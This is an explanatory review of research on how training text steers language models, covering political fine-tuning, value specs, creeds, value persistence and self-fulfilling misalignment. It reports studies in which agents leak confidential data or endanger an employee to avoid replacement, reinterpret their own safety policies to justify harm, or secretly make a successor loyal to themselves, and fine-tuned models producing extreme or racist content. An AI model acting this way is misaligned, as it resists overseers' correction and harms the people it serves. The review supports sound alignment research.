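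Some of these answers attributed inequality between ethnic groups to inherited differences in ability or temperament, in the same measured prose as the training data. The left-trained model produced its most extreme material under leading prompts. When the researchers asked for the strongest case for violent revolution, for example, it argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. This is weaker evidence that the model's position had changed, because they had asked for such an argument.

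### Musical taste and tone

Another pair of datasets contained 100 questions about music. One set of answers suggested a conservative, working-class American who prefers country, and the other a progressive listener who prefers pop, indie and hip-hop. The country set moved GPT-4.1 right by an average of 0.22 on the ten political and social topics, slightly more than the economics answers had. The progressive set moved it left by 0.15. After training on the country set, the model produced extreme content in 51% of its answers to the eight open questions. Some of the training answers expressed cultural attitudes as well as musical preferences, such as one that recommended Johnny Cash for children and added that lyrics should not be filthy.

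A third pair contrasted a classical-music snob with an enthusiast for popular music. After training on the snob's answers, the model moved right on personal relationships but slightly left on the environment, and its average hardly changed. Graham and colleagues think this is because a snobbish music professor is not clearly left-wing or right-wing.

The researchers then rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual friendly style, keeping their content and structure. The average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.13 for the right-leaning set and from +0.19 to +0.16 for the left-leaning set. The most alarming result had been the rate of extreme answers to the eight open questions, and it fell from 28% to 2%, so the academic style had contributed a great deal to it.

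Tone may also explain most of the shift after balanced training. When the researchers rewrote the balanced answers in the friendly style, the shift shrank from −0.05 to about −0.02.

The tone of training text can affect a model's behavior even when the facts are right. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned one model on accurate food safety advice written in plain scientific language and another on accurate advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine. They then tested how both responded to users who described dangerous plans, such as giving up insulin. On a scale where 1 means full pushback, the model trained on scientific language scored 0.82 and the one trained on the wellness voice scored 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the original model.

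### Five examples in the context

Fine-tuning may only bring out associations that the original model already has. To test this, Graham and colleagues put five randomly chosen training examples into the original model's context and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different draws and compared the average shift with the fine-tuned model's. They call the difference "amplification".

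| Training examples | Questions | Shift after fine-tuning | Shift with five examples in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | New economics questions | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Right-leaning | Ten other topics | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Left-leaning | New economics questions | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Left-leaning | Ten other topics | +0.21 | +0.15 |

On economics, putting five examples in the prompt reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning for both sides. On other topics, it reproduced about 70% of the leftward shift but almost none of the rightward one. The researchers observe that the gap between prompting and fine-tuning is largest where safety training would normally suppress an answer, and suggest that fine-tuning can override that training while prompting cannot. However, the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples and the prompted one was given only five, so the comparison does not isolate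 the effect of the method.

Graham and colleagues recommend the five-example prompt as a low-compute preview of fine-tuning, but warn that fine-tuning may shift topics on which the preview shows no change. For the right-leaning economics data, this warning matters more than the recommendation. The preview would have shown no average change outside economics and a small leftward move on criminal justice, but fine-tuning moved the model to the right on criminal justice.

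### Inferring an author

Tax questions contain no information about prison sentences, so something else must explain how training on them could change a model's answers about sentencing. Graham and colleagues propose that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would. During pretraining, a model reads many authors whose opinions on different subjects are correlated. If the model has learned those correlations, evidence of an author's economic views is also evidence of their views on crime.

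A small calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could work. Suppose there are only two types of author, conservatives and everyone else, and the model starts with a 10% probability that the author is conservative. Suppose also that a conservative is twice as likely as anyone else to write each of the training answers. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after n answers:

odds of a conservative author = (1/9) × 2ⁿ

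After five answers the odds are 32 to 9, or a probability of 78%. If a conservative favours longer prison sentences with probability 0.8 and other authors do so with probability 0.3, the probability of an answer favouring longer sentences is the average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each type of author.

| Training answers seen | Probability that the author is conservative | Probability of favouring longer sentences |
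|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% |
| 5 | 78% | 69% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% |

The model's answer about sentencing changes although no training example mentions crime. The calculation also shows why answers with only a slight slant can have a large effect, since many weak clues to the same author add up. Real clues overlap, so the probability would rise more slowly than calculated. Fine-tuning also adjusts weights without explicitly calculating odds. The starting probabilities depend on earlier training, and a developer's written statement of principles can change how a model generalises from the same examples.

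Other evidence shows that models connect descriptions of people with political positions. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues gave seven open-weight models short descriptions of invented people and had them take the Political Compass Test in character. The themes in a description were associated with shifts in particular political directions, even when the description had no explicit political label. The experiment used only prompts, so it supports the first half of the proposed mechanism, that the associations exist, but does not show whether fine-tuning works through them.

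Two of Graham and colleagues' results are harder to explain if the model is only inferring who wrote the text. Five left-leaning examples in the context moved the model on other topics, but five right-leaning examples did not, though safety training might account for that. More oddly, when asked to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork, the left-trained models chose left more often and the right-trained models chose right slightly more often. Conservatives aren't known to prefer right turns, so simple associations between words probably play some part too.

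Harmful training data can produce a related effect called emergent misalignment. According to Graham and colleagues, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it behave badly on tasks unrelated to code.

### Whether any fine-tuning would do the same

The most serious challenge to these findings is that fine-tuning might change political scores whatever the training text contains. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small open-weight models on four kinds of task, such as conversation and summarising. For each task they used one neutral dataset, such as film reviews or mathematics problems, and one political dataset, such as news articles or voters' conversations with chatbots. They varied the prompts and settings and obtained 2,693 complete test results.

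With four models, four tasks and two axes, each type of data could change 32 scores. The neutral data significantly changed 26 of them and the political data 24. Kamal and colleagues concluded that the models' scores change regardless of content. They doubt that the test is valid for language models, since people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae.

This is a strong reason to distrust any study that only compares a fine-tuned model with the original. Content may still have an effect, because two datasets can both change a score significantly and still change it differently. On the social axis, the neutral and political versions differed significantly in at least 13 of the 16 pairs. For Llama 3 on the conversation task, the neutral and political datasets moved the social score in opposite directions and left the two models 2.25 points apart on the 20-point scale.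 Kamal and colleagues had no matched left-leaning and right-leaning datasets, so they could not test whether the direction of a text's slant predicts the direction of the shift.

Graham and colleagues' three economics sets share the same questions, style and training settings, so an effect of fine-tuning in general should push all three models the same way. Instead, the left-trained and right-trained versions of GPT-4.1 moved in opposite directions and ended 0.40 apart. The version trained on the balanced set shifted by −0.05, which gives a rough idea of how much movement came from academic economics text without a deliberate slant.

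That movement was to the right, which has at least two possible explanations. Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications relative to the original model. The model may also have become more neutral, since balanced training lowered its average score on new economics questions from 0.54 to 0.50, the middle of the scale. In either case, a comparison with the original model overstates the effect of the right-leaning content and understates the effect of the left-leaning content.

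A judge might also mistake style for politics, so the researchers repeated the test without one. They gave the models 159 forced choices between a left-coded and a right-coded option and counted how often each model chose each side. The right-trained version of GPT-4.1 chose the left-coded option 23% of the time, the balanced version 60% and the left-trained version 84%. The researchers also compared the models' answers to 1,506 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of American Democrats and Republicans. The models came out in the same order, although the differences were small.

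In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) found that models without political fine-tuning often avoid ideological questions instead of taking a side, and they argue that fixed scales hide this. Some of the change in forced choices after fine-tuning could therefore come from a model becoming more willing to answer. But that would not explain why left-leaning and right-leaning data had opposite effects, since willingness to answer has no political direction.

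As a negative control, the researchers asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Scores on these questions barely moved after the economics training. This rules out a general drift in the judge's scores, but it does little to address the objection, because a model's politics could drift without affecting what it writes about jigsaws. A better control would be to train the model on non-political text and then ask it political questions.

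Graham and colleagues included such a condition when they repeated the experiment with Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open-weight model from Google. The objection is stronger for this model. By the judge's scores, accurate answers about food safety moved Gemma 0.032 to the right, almost as far as the right-leaning economics answers did. The balanced economics answers moved it furthest.

| Economics data used to train Gemma-3 12B | Shift in the judge's score | Change in left-coded choices |
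|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.039 | −17.9 points |
| Balanced | −0.060 | −6.5 points |
| Left-leaning | +0.087 | +6.9 points |

The three sets returned to the expected order in the forced choices, and the right-leaning answers had by far the largest effect. The judge's scores alone would not have shown that right-leaning content steered Gemma to the right, because on those scores the control text moved it further right. The left-leaning data had a clear effect by both measures.

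The evidence that slanted content steers a model is therefore strongest for GPT-4.1, where the three versions rank in the same order on the judge's scores, the forced choices and the survey. But Graham and colleagues trained only one final model on each dataset, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs.

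## Training on philosophical texts and statements of principle

Graham and colleagues used economics answers that had a political slant but stated no principles. Philosophers state principles and argue for them in their books, as developers do in the documents that set out how their models should behave. A model trained on such a text may learn only to write like its author. The earliest experiments did not test whether it also applies the author's principles to a new decision.

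### A model of Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without selecting the best. Then 425 participants tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

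Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, below the 80% the researchers had predicted. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well, at 48%, and ordinary participants did not do significantly better than chance. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), which also reports these results, concludes that people can no longer reliably recognise machine-written text by reading it.

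The experts therefore chose a machine-written answer about half the time. Some of the model's convincing answers, however, misstated Dennett's views. The experiment also gave the model no decisions to make. A model could write good paragraphs about free will in Dennett's style and still give the same advice on prison sentences as it did before training. A test of steering would need practical questions that do not mention Dennett, and a second copy of the model trained on another philosopher for comparison.

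### Eighty answers about values

An earlier experiment with GPT-3 focused on positions instead of style. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) first wrote down the positions they wanted a model to take on eight sensitive subjects, guided by US and international human rights law. For example, they wanted it to oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and science. The other ten, including "What makes a person beautiful?", covered subjects on which the model had done badly.

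Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of many sizes on these answers, which came to fewer than 28,000 words. As a control, they trained other copies on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. Human raters then read the models' answers to new questions, without knowing which model had produced each one, and scored from 1 to 5 how well they matched the written positions.

The models trained on the 80 answers scored higher than the original models and the control models, and the effect was largest in the largest models. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, so the models had done more than memorise answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the training brought out what GPT-3 had already learned from similar text during pretraining. If so, a few thousand words can be enough because the model has already learned the position, and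 the method may work less well for cultures that the pretraining data represents poorly.

Some of the difference from the control may come from learning how to answer a question, because the 80 texts were answers to questions, the control passages were ordinary prose, and GPT-3 had not been trained as an assistant. The training also produced new stereotypes. The original models tended to associate Jewish people with derogatory words and genocide, while the retrained models emphasised intelligence.

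PALMS went further than the Dennett experiment by testing whether a model would apply a position to new questions. It still measured only what the model wrote about a principle, not whether the model acted on it.

### Reading the principles before the examples

Developers usually teach a constitution, also called a model spec, by fine-tuning the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec requires. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, argue that such conversations leave the reasons for the behaviour open, so a model may learn the right behaviour for the wrong reason and go astray in a new situation. They add a stage before the fine-tuning:

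1. The developer writes a spec that sets out principles and explains them.
2. A language model writes a large and varied set of documents that discuss the spec.
3. The developer trains the model on these documents, as if they were ordinary pretraining text.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

Anthropic has also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI. Li and colleagues' method is easiest to follow in a toy example about cheese.

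Li and colleagues wrote conversations in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. A person might have these preferences because cream cheese is cheap and easy to find, because it is American, or because of its taste. The researchers then wrote two specs, one attributing the preferences to valuing affordability and the other to valuing American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

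The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on documents about American culture took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The pattern held on average over four training runs with different random seeds. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

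The two copies had identical fine-tuning, so it cannot explain why they differed. Each spec also serves as a control for the other, since both copies were trained on machine-written documents that explained the same preferences. The cheese experiment is therefore strong evidence that the content of documents can steer a model, although the values were simple and the model was small.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why both stages might be needed. Suppose that after reading about affordability, the model assigns the explanations the probabilities in the middle column below. Suppose also that the first three explanations predict each cheese preference with certainty, while a model with no consistent preference would state each one half the time. After five examples, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities in the right-hand column.

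| Explanation of the assistant's choices | After the documents | After five cheese examples |
|---|---|---|
| It values affordable things | 30% | 58% |
| It values American things | 5% | 10% |
| It likes certain cheeses and nothing more follows | 15% | 29% |
| It has no consistent preference | 50% | 3% |

The examples nearly rule out the last explanation, but affordability remains six times as likely as American culture. Only the documents can change that ratio. This is only an analogy for training, but it fits both of Li and colleagues' findings, that the documents determined which value the model learned and that the conversations strengthened it.

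### An agent that learns it will be replaced

Li and colleagues next tested whether principles would affect what a model does. In these tests, the model works as an email agent for a company. It learns from messages that the company may replace it, and it could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. To behave well, it has to accept being replaced.

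The spec for this experiment addressed self-preservation directly. It explained how fear of shutdown can distort judgement, and why a model that knows only part of a situation should distrust the argument that a good end justifies harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist teaching about impermanence to encourage calm about the parts of the model's existence that will end. The fine-tuning conversations were short exchanges without tools, so they did not resemble the email tests.

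The baseline was a version of deliberative alignment, in which the developer fine-tunes a model on example conversations that include the assistant's written reasoning. The table gives the average percentage of tests in which each model took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
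| Spec documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The fall from 68% to 5% combines the effects of both stages. Compared with training on the conversations alone, the full method lowered the rate by 43 points for Qwen2.5 but by only 7 points for Qwen3, which had already improved greatly from the conversations. The documents also made written reasoning less important. On both models, spec documents followed by conversations without reasoning worked better than conversations with reasoning and no documents.

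The advantage narrows as fine-tuning increases. Li and colleagues kept the spec documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many when the conversations had no reasoning and about a tenth as many when they did. But at the high end of the conversation range, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents if the conversations included reasoning.

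By then, both versions of Qwen3 had harmful-action rates close to zero. The documents may add nothing once a model has had enough fine-tuning, or the test may have become too easy to reveal a difference. Li and colleagues call for harder tests to settle this. This part of the study also used only one training run per condition. For a developer that can do extensive fine-tuning, the method's value is therefore less certain than it appears from the 5% figure.

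### Reasons compared with more rules

The comparison with the baseline does not separate the effect of the spec's content from the effect of additional training on documents. Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer, because every model in it was trained on the same amount of text about a spec. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third, equally long as the second, divided each rule into many detailed subrules.

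Developers disagree about whether a spec should mainly explain values or list rules. A model that understands why a rule exists may work out what to do in cases the rule's author did not foresee. But values can be vague, and a long list of rules leaves less to interpretation. Li and colleagues trace some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution to this disagreement.

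Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the rules alone. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and counted cases where a model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action, which they call policy misuse.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

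For Qwen2.5, reasons reduced policy misuse much more than subrules of the same total length. This is evidence that explanations can have an effect that added detail does not. The difference for Qwen3 was only two points, because misuse was already rare. Policy misuse is only one kind of bad reasoning, so the table does not show that reasons reduced harmful actions by ten points more than subrules did.

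### Whether the philosophy does the work

The spec with Buddhist ideas also contained practical arguments about fear and uncertainty. The 5% result came from training on all of this together, so the experiment cannot show that the passages on impermanence made a difference. To isolate their effect, a researcher could train one copy of a model on the full spec, a second on a version that swaps those passages for secular reasons of the same length for accepting replacement, and a third on a version that swaps them for neutral text about shutdown. If the first two copies behaved equally well and better than the third, the benefit would have come from giving the model reasons, whether Buddhist or secular. Researchers have also prompted models with contemplative text, but that does not test the effect of training on it.

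In *Beyond Creed*, Zhang (2026) ran a similar comparison with an invented religion. In the faith of the Borrowed Spark, an AI follows the Twelve Commandments of Saint Lumina, which restate ordinary safety rules in sacred language. According to one commandment, the Spark "was given to illuminate, not to forge instruments of destruction." Zhang wanted to know whether a model would refuse harmful requests more reliably if it learned safety as part of its identity rather than as a list of external rules.

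Zhang made four training sets of 130 examples each. All four used the same harmful requests and attempts to trick the model, and three used the same harmless questions, but a teacher model wrote the answers under different instructions:

- **Rule list:** twelve safety rules in plain language.
- **Creed:** the same safety content as commandments of the faith.
- **Creed with identity examples:** the creed again, with 20 of the 30 harmless questions replaced by exercises in which the assistant describes what it is and reflects on its commitments.
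- **Direct wording:** similar commitments in a professional tone, with no religion and no statements about identity.

Zhang fine-tuned three small models on each set and tested them on 320 requests for harmful or copyrighted material. Two language models judged the answers, and Zhang reviewed the cases where they disagreed. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Training set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Average |
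|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.4% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| Rule list | 64.1% | 61.3% | 52.8% | 59.4% |
| Creed | 67.8% | 62.8% | 57.5% | 62.7% |
| Creed with identity examples | 63.7% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 60.4% |
| Direct wording | 74.4% | 74.1% | 76.9% | 75.1% |

The direct wording beat the creed on all three models, by 6.6 to 19.4 points. The creed did slightly better than the rule list, and the difference was statistically significant for Llama and Gemma. Adding the exercises about identity lowered the average. A model can therefore gain more from the same safety content without the religious and personal language, at least with so little training data.

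Zhang does not claim to have found the exact cause. The direct answers were also shorter and more decisive than the creed answers, and a model trained on firm refusals may simply learn to refuse more. Some of Gemma's apparent refusals on copyright were confused requests for a missing passage. Scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests hardly changed, which Zhang took as evidence against excessive refusal, but such tests would not show whether a model refuses harmless requests.

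The result also has limited bearing on Buddhism. Buddhist writing is extensive, whereas no model could have read commentaries on the Borrowed Spark during pretraining. If Solaiman and Dennison are right that a small dataset works by drawing on text the model was already trained on, a real tradition could have effects that an invented one lacks. Zhang also measured refusals, not what an agent does when refusing has bad consequences, and suggests that larger models might make better use of a creed. The experiment does show why a philosophical spec should be compared with a plainly worded one containing the same commitments before anyone credits the philosophy for the results.

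### Whether trained values last

A developer that teaches a model values during midtraining will normally train it for other purposes afterwards. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested how this later training affects a model's compassion for animals. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 machine-written texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions and summarising, and another on 5,000 examples of computer programming.

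The researchers also trained two copies with reinforcement learning to see whether the type of training mattered. One copy was trained on 1,500 examples from a different helpfulness dataset, and the other on 1,500 from the programming dataset. All the models then answered 30 English questions from ANIMA, a test of moral reasoning about animals, and another language model scored the answers.

| Training after the compassion texts | ANIMA score |
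|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Fine-tuning on programming | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on programming | 30.3% |

Fine-tuning on helpfulness lowered the score by almost 25 points, while fine-tuning on programming made no statistically significant difference. One question came from a farmer with several hundred wild horses on the property. The helpfulness model received no marks for an answer that recommended culling and fencing, gave a price per animal, and did not mention suffering. The programming model received full marks. It also said culling might be the most effective immediate option, but it discussed the ethical problems and described alternatives such as fertility control.

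The finding that programming data preserves compassion holds only for fine-tuning. Under reinforcement learning, both kinds of data significantly reduced the compassion score, though programming data reduced it less. The two reinforcement learning runs also used different reward models, the systems that score outputs during training, so the type of data may not be the only reason for the difference.

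Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training disturbs the parts of a model that handle moral questions because being helpful and answering moral questions both involve giving advice and opinions, while programming has little in common with either. They did not measure this inside the models. The helpfulness model may also have become worse in general. It scored 22% on the test's control questions, compared with 56% before fine-tuning and 78% for the programming model. Its training data is also known for errors and poorly written answers. Without a third subject such as mathematics, the experiment cannot show whether helpfulness data is unusually harmful or programming data unusually safe.

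A second test, of general moral reasoning, gave unstable results. In one run, with 67 English questions, the programming model scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness model. In another, also with 67 English questions, the gap was only 2.8 points and not statistically significant. The difference on animal compassion was more consistent, and it also appeared on questions in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

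Every model in the experiment was trained on the compassion texts, so the scores show how later training changed the models but not how much of their remaining compassion came from those texts. To measure that, the researchers would need to give the same helpfulness training to a copy of Llama that had not been trained on the texts and compare its scores with theirs.

The method of later training also matters when the data directly contradicts a value. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of the two, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. They scored each copy as

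agreement = D / (D + R)

where D is the number of questions on which the model gave the Democratic majority's answer and R the number on which it gave the Republican majority's. A score of 0.5 means that it favoured neither party. After the first round, the copies ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

A second round of ordinary fine-tuning could bring every copy back to 0.5 with a mixture that was 40% to 60% Democratic. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, preserved more of the original leaning. With this method, a balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and a strongly partisan copy needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to return to 0.5. With some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture could bring some copies back to 0.5.

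These were short survey answers, not philosophical texts, and the later training covered the same political questions. Helpfulness data, by contrast, contains little about animals. The two studies suggest that, depending on the methods, a trained value can fade under later training that doesn't address it, yet survive training against it, so developers have to test for the value again after each stage.

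### Predicting which values generalise

A constitution lists many values, and training a model on one value can strengthen or weaken others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these side effects before training. They fine-tuned separate copies of four open-weight models on one value at a time, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They then tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict.

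Suppose a model acts on the value of honesty with an average score of a before it trains on humility, and a′ afterward. The researchers define the effect of humility training on honesty as

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

If training raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7, it closes half the distance to perfect honesty, so G is 0.5. If training lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.2, G is −0.5.

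The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one affected the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. The models' internal activations were a much better predictor. For each value, the researchers recorded the difference between the activations for answers that supported it and answers that opposed it. The similarity of these differences had a correlation of 0.45 with the effects of training, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89 for this kind of measure. Reading a constitution is therefore a poor way to judge which of its values will reinforce one another in training, and even comparing activations leaves much of the variation unexplained.

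The same measure helped predict whether a model would keep to its values under pressure. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values each. They then inserted an answer that violated the model's values into the conversation, as if the model had given it, and checked whether the model continued in that direction. Models trained on sets with more similar activations resisted better, with a correlation of 0.43. Sets with more similar descriptions had no statistically significant advantage. The researchers drew the six values in each set at random, whereas a real constitution contains many more values, chosen to fit together.

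## Training on writing about AI

Language models are trained on many texts about how AI systems behave or might behave, including science fiction, news reports and research papers. Many of these texts describe machines that deceive people, seize power or resist being switched off. In 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that a model that learns to predict such accounts may behave the same way when it acts as an AI itself. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend.

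The hypothesis also covers nonfiction. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* includes discussions of AI safety among the texts that could shape a model's expectations, so a paper that warns about deceptive AI could have the same effect as a film script.

Turner called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in an interview for Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He pointed out that the misbehaviour researchers now find in models closely resembles what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions. Separating these explanations requires changing what a model reads about AI and measuring the result.

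### The alignment prior

Models can adopt behaviour that their training data describes. In one experiment that Transformer describes, a model's fine-tuning data included the statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt identified the model as Latent's AI, the model answered in German.

Tice and colleagues use "alignment prior" to mean the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model (one without post-training) draws on when it is prompted to play a certain character. If the prompt says it is an AI assistant, the prior would depend on what the model has read about AI assistants.

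Post-training teaches the assistant to behave differently, but only with examples of some situations. In a very different situation, the model may fall back on the prior. A simple formula shows what would follow:

misaligned rate = w × q + (1 − w) × p

Here p is the rate of misaligned behaviour under the prior, q is the rate that post-training teaches, and w is how far post-training governs the situation, from 0 to 1. The invented numbers below are for two models with different priors and the same post-training, with q at 2%.

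| Situation | Prior of 40% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, w = 0.95 | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Unfamiliar task, w = 0.3 | 28.6% | 7.6% |

The two models behave almost identically in conversation but differ by 21 points on the unfamiliar task. Real models do not mix two sources of behaviour in fixed proportions, but the example shows how a bad prior could go unnoticed until a developer gives the model a new kind of work.

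### Four models with different reading

To test the hypothesis, Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights, using about 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. They compared four versions:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same kind of text after a keyword filter had removed most writing about AI.
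- **Misalignment added:** ordinary web text plus machine-written documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action.
- **Alignment added:** ordinary web text plus machine-written documents in which an AI faces the same sort of choice and acts well.

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. They were written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction and other genres, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

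The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers generated documents about similar scenarios, averaging about 2,800 of each kind per question. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on a textbook, which served as a held-out test.

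The table gives the percentage of questions on which each base model chose the misaligned option.

| Model | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment added | 9% | 6% |

The two sets of added documents are good controls for each other because both are machine-written, cover the same scenarios and are about the same size. The models trained on them differed by 34 points on the held-out questions, so the content of the documents steered the models, including on questions that no document was written to match.

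The result for the filtered model supports Turner's hypothesis less directly. The filter removed stories about evil machines, but also documents that merely named an AI company or used a technical term such as "large language models". Its false positives included articles about biology and the military. The experiment therefore shows the effect of removing nearly all discussion of AI, and the improvement may not have come from removing stories about villains.

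Adding such stories raised the misaligned rate by 6 points on the matching questions and made no difference on the held-out ones. This effect is much weaker than one might expect from the hypothesis.

The scores near 50% also need careful interpretation, because a model that chose at random would score 50%. So would a model that always chose the first option, since the researchers presented every question in both orders. The unfiltered model favoured one position more than the other models did, so some of its misaligned answers may reflect position bias. Such bias cannot explain the alignment-added model's 6%.

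### When the model reads the documents

The weak effect of the misalignment documents depended on when the models read them. Tice and colleagues trained more versions that read the added documents only during midtraining, or only in a short stage of one billion tokens after it. These versions read about 500 million tokens of added documents, a tenth as many as the versions that read them throughout.

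All the models then received the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The next table shows how often the models made misaligned choices on the held-out questions before and after post-training. Part of the change may come from the prompt, which called the base models an AI and the post-trained models a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

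| Added documents | When the model read them | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| None, writing about AI removed | – | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Misalignment | Throughout | 40.1% | 14.5% |
| Misalignment | Midtraining only | 59.8% | 38.0% |
| Misalignment | After midtraining | 67.9% | 38.1% |
| Alignment | Throughout | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Alignment | Midtraining only | 4.3% | 13.3% |
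| Alignment | After midtraining | 0.6% | 8.7% |

When the base models were trained on the misalignment documents late in training, the effect did generalise to the held-out questions, with rates well above 50%. This fits the tendency for late text to have more influence. The 40% in the first table is therefore not evidence that accounts of misaligned AI are harmless.

After post-training, the model trained on misalignment documents throughout did much better than the unfiltered one, at 14.5% against 31.3%. On the questions with matching documents, it scored 21% and the unfiltered model 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove bad behaviour more easily from a model that learned early to represent it, but they did not test this. They could not explain why the same model had also become less misaligned early in midtraining, before any post-training and while it was still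 being trained on misalignment documents.

Post-training did not remove the harm from documents read late in training. Models that had read them were still about 7 points worse than the unfiltered model, though the gap was only 2 to 4 points when the prompt was simply "You are an AI assistant." The benefit from alignment documents was larger and more consistent, and it persisted after further fine-tuning on over 700 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions.

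Adding alignment documents worked better than filtering bad examples out of the web text. Doing both gave the base models small further gains in most cases, but these gains largely disappeared after post-training. The alignment documents reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### What the questions can measure

The researchers wrote the documents to match the test, so the fall from 45% to 9% on the matching questions partly measures how well the model learned the expected answers. The held-out questions only partly address this problem because, although they come from a different source, the same model wrote them in the same two-choice format, and they cover similar risks.

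Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to give characters such as Huckleberry Finn a loyal AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about dangerous situations did. Fiction devotes many tokens to plot and scenery, and a small model may be unable to apply a loyal companion's conduct to a decision about its own shutdown. But the successful documents may also have worked mainly because they resembled the questions.

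Choosing between two written options is also much easier than resisting temptation during a long task. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can therefore easily tell which answers are right, and could give them without behaving well as an agent. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for realistic agent tests, and each came from a single training run.

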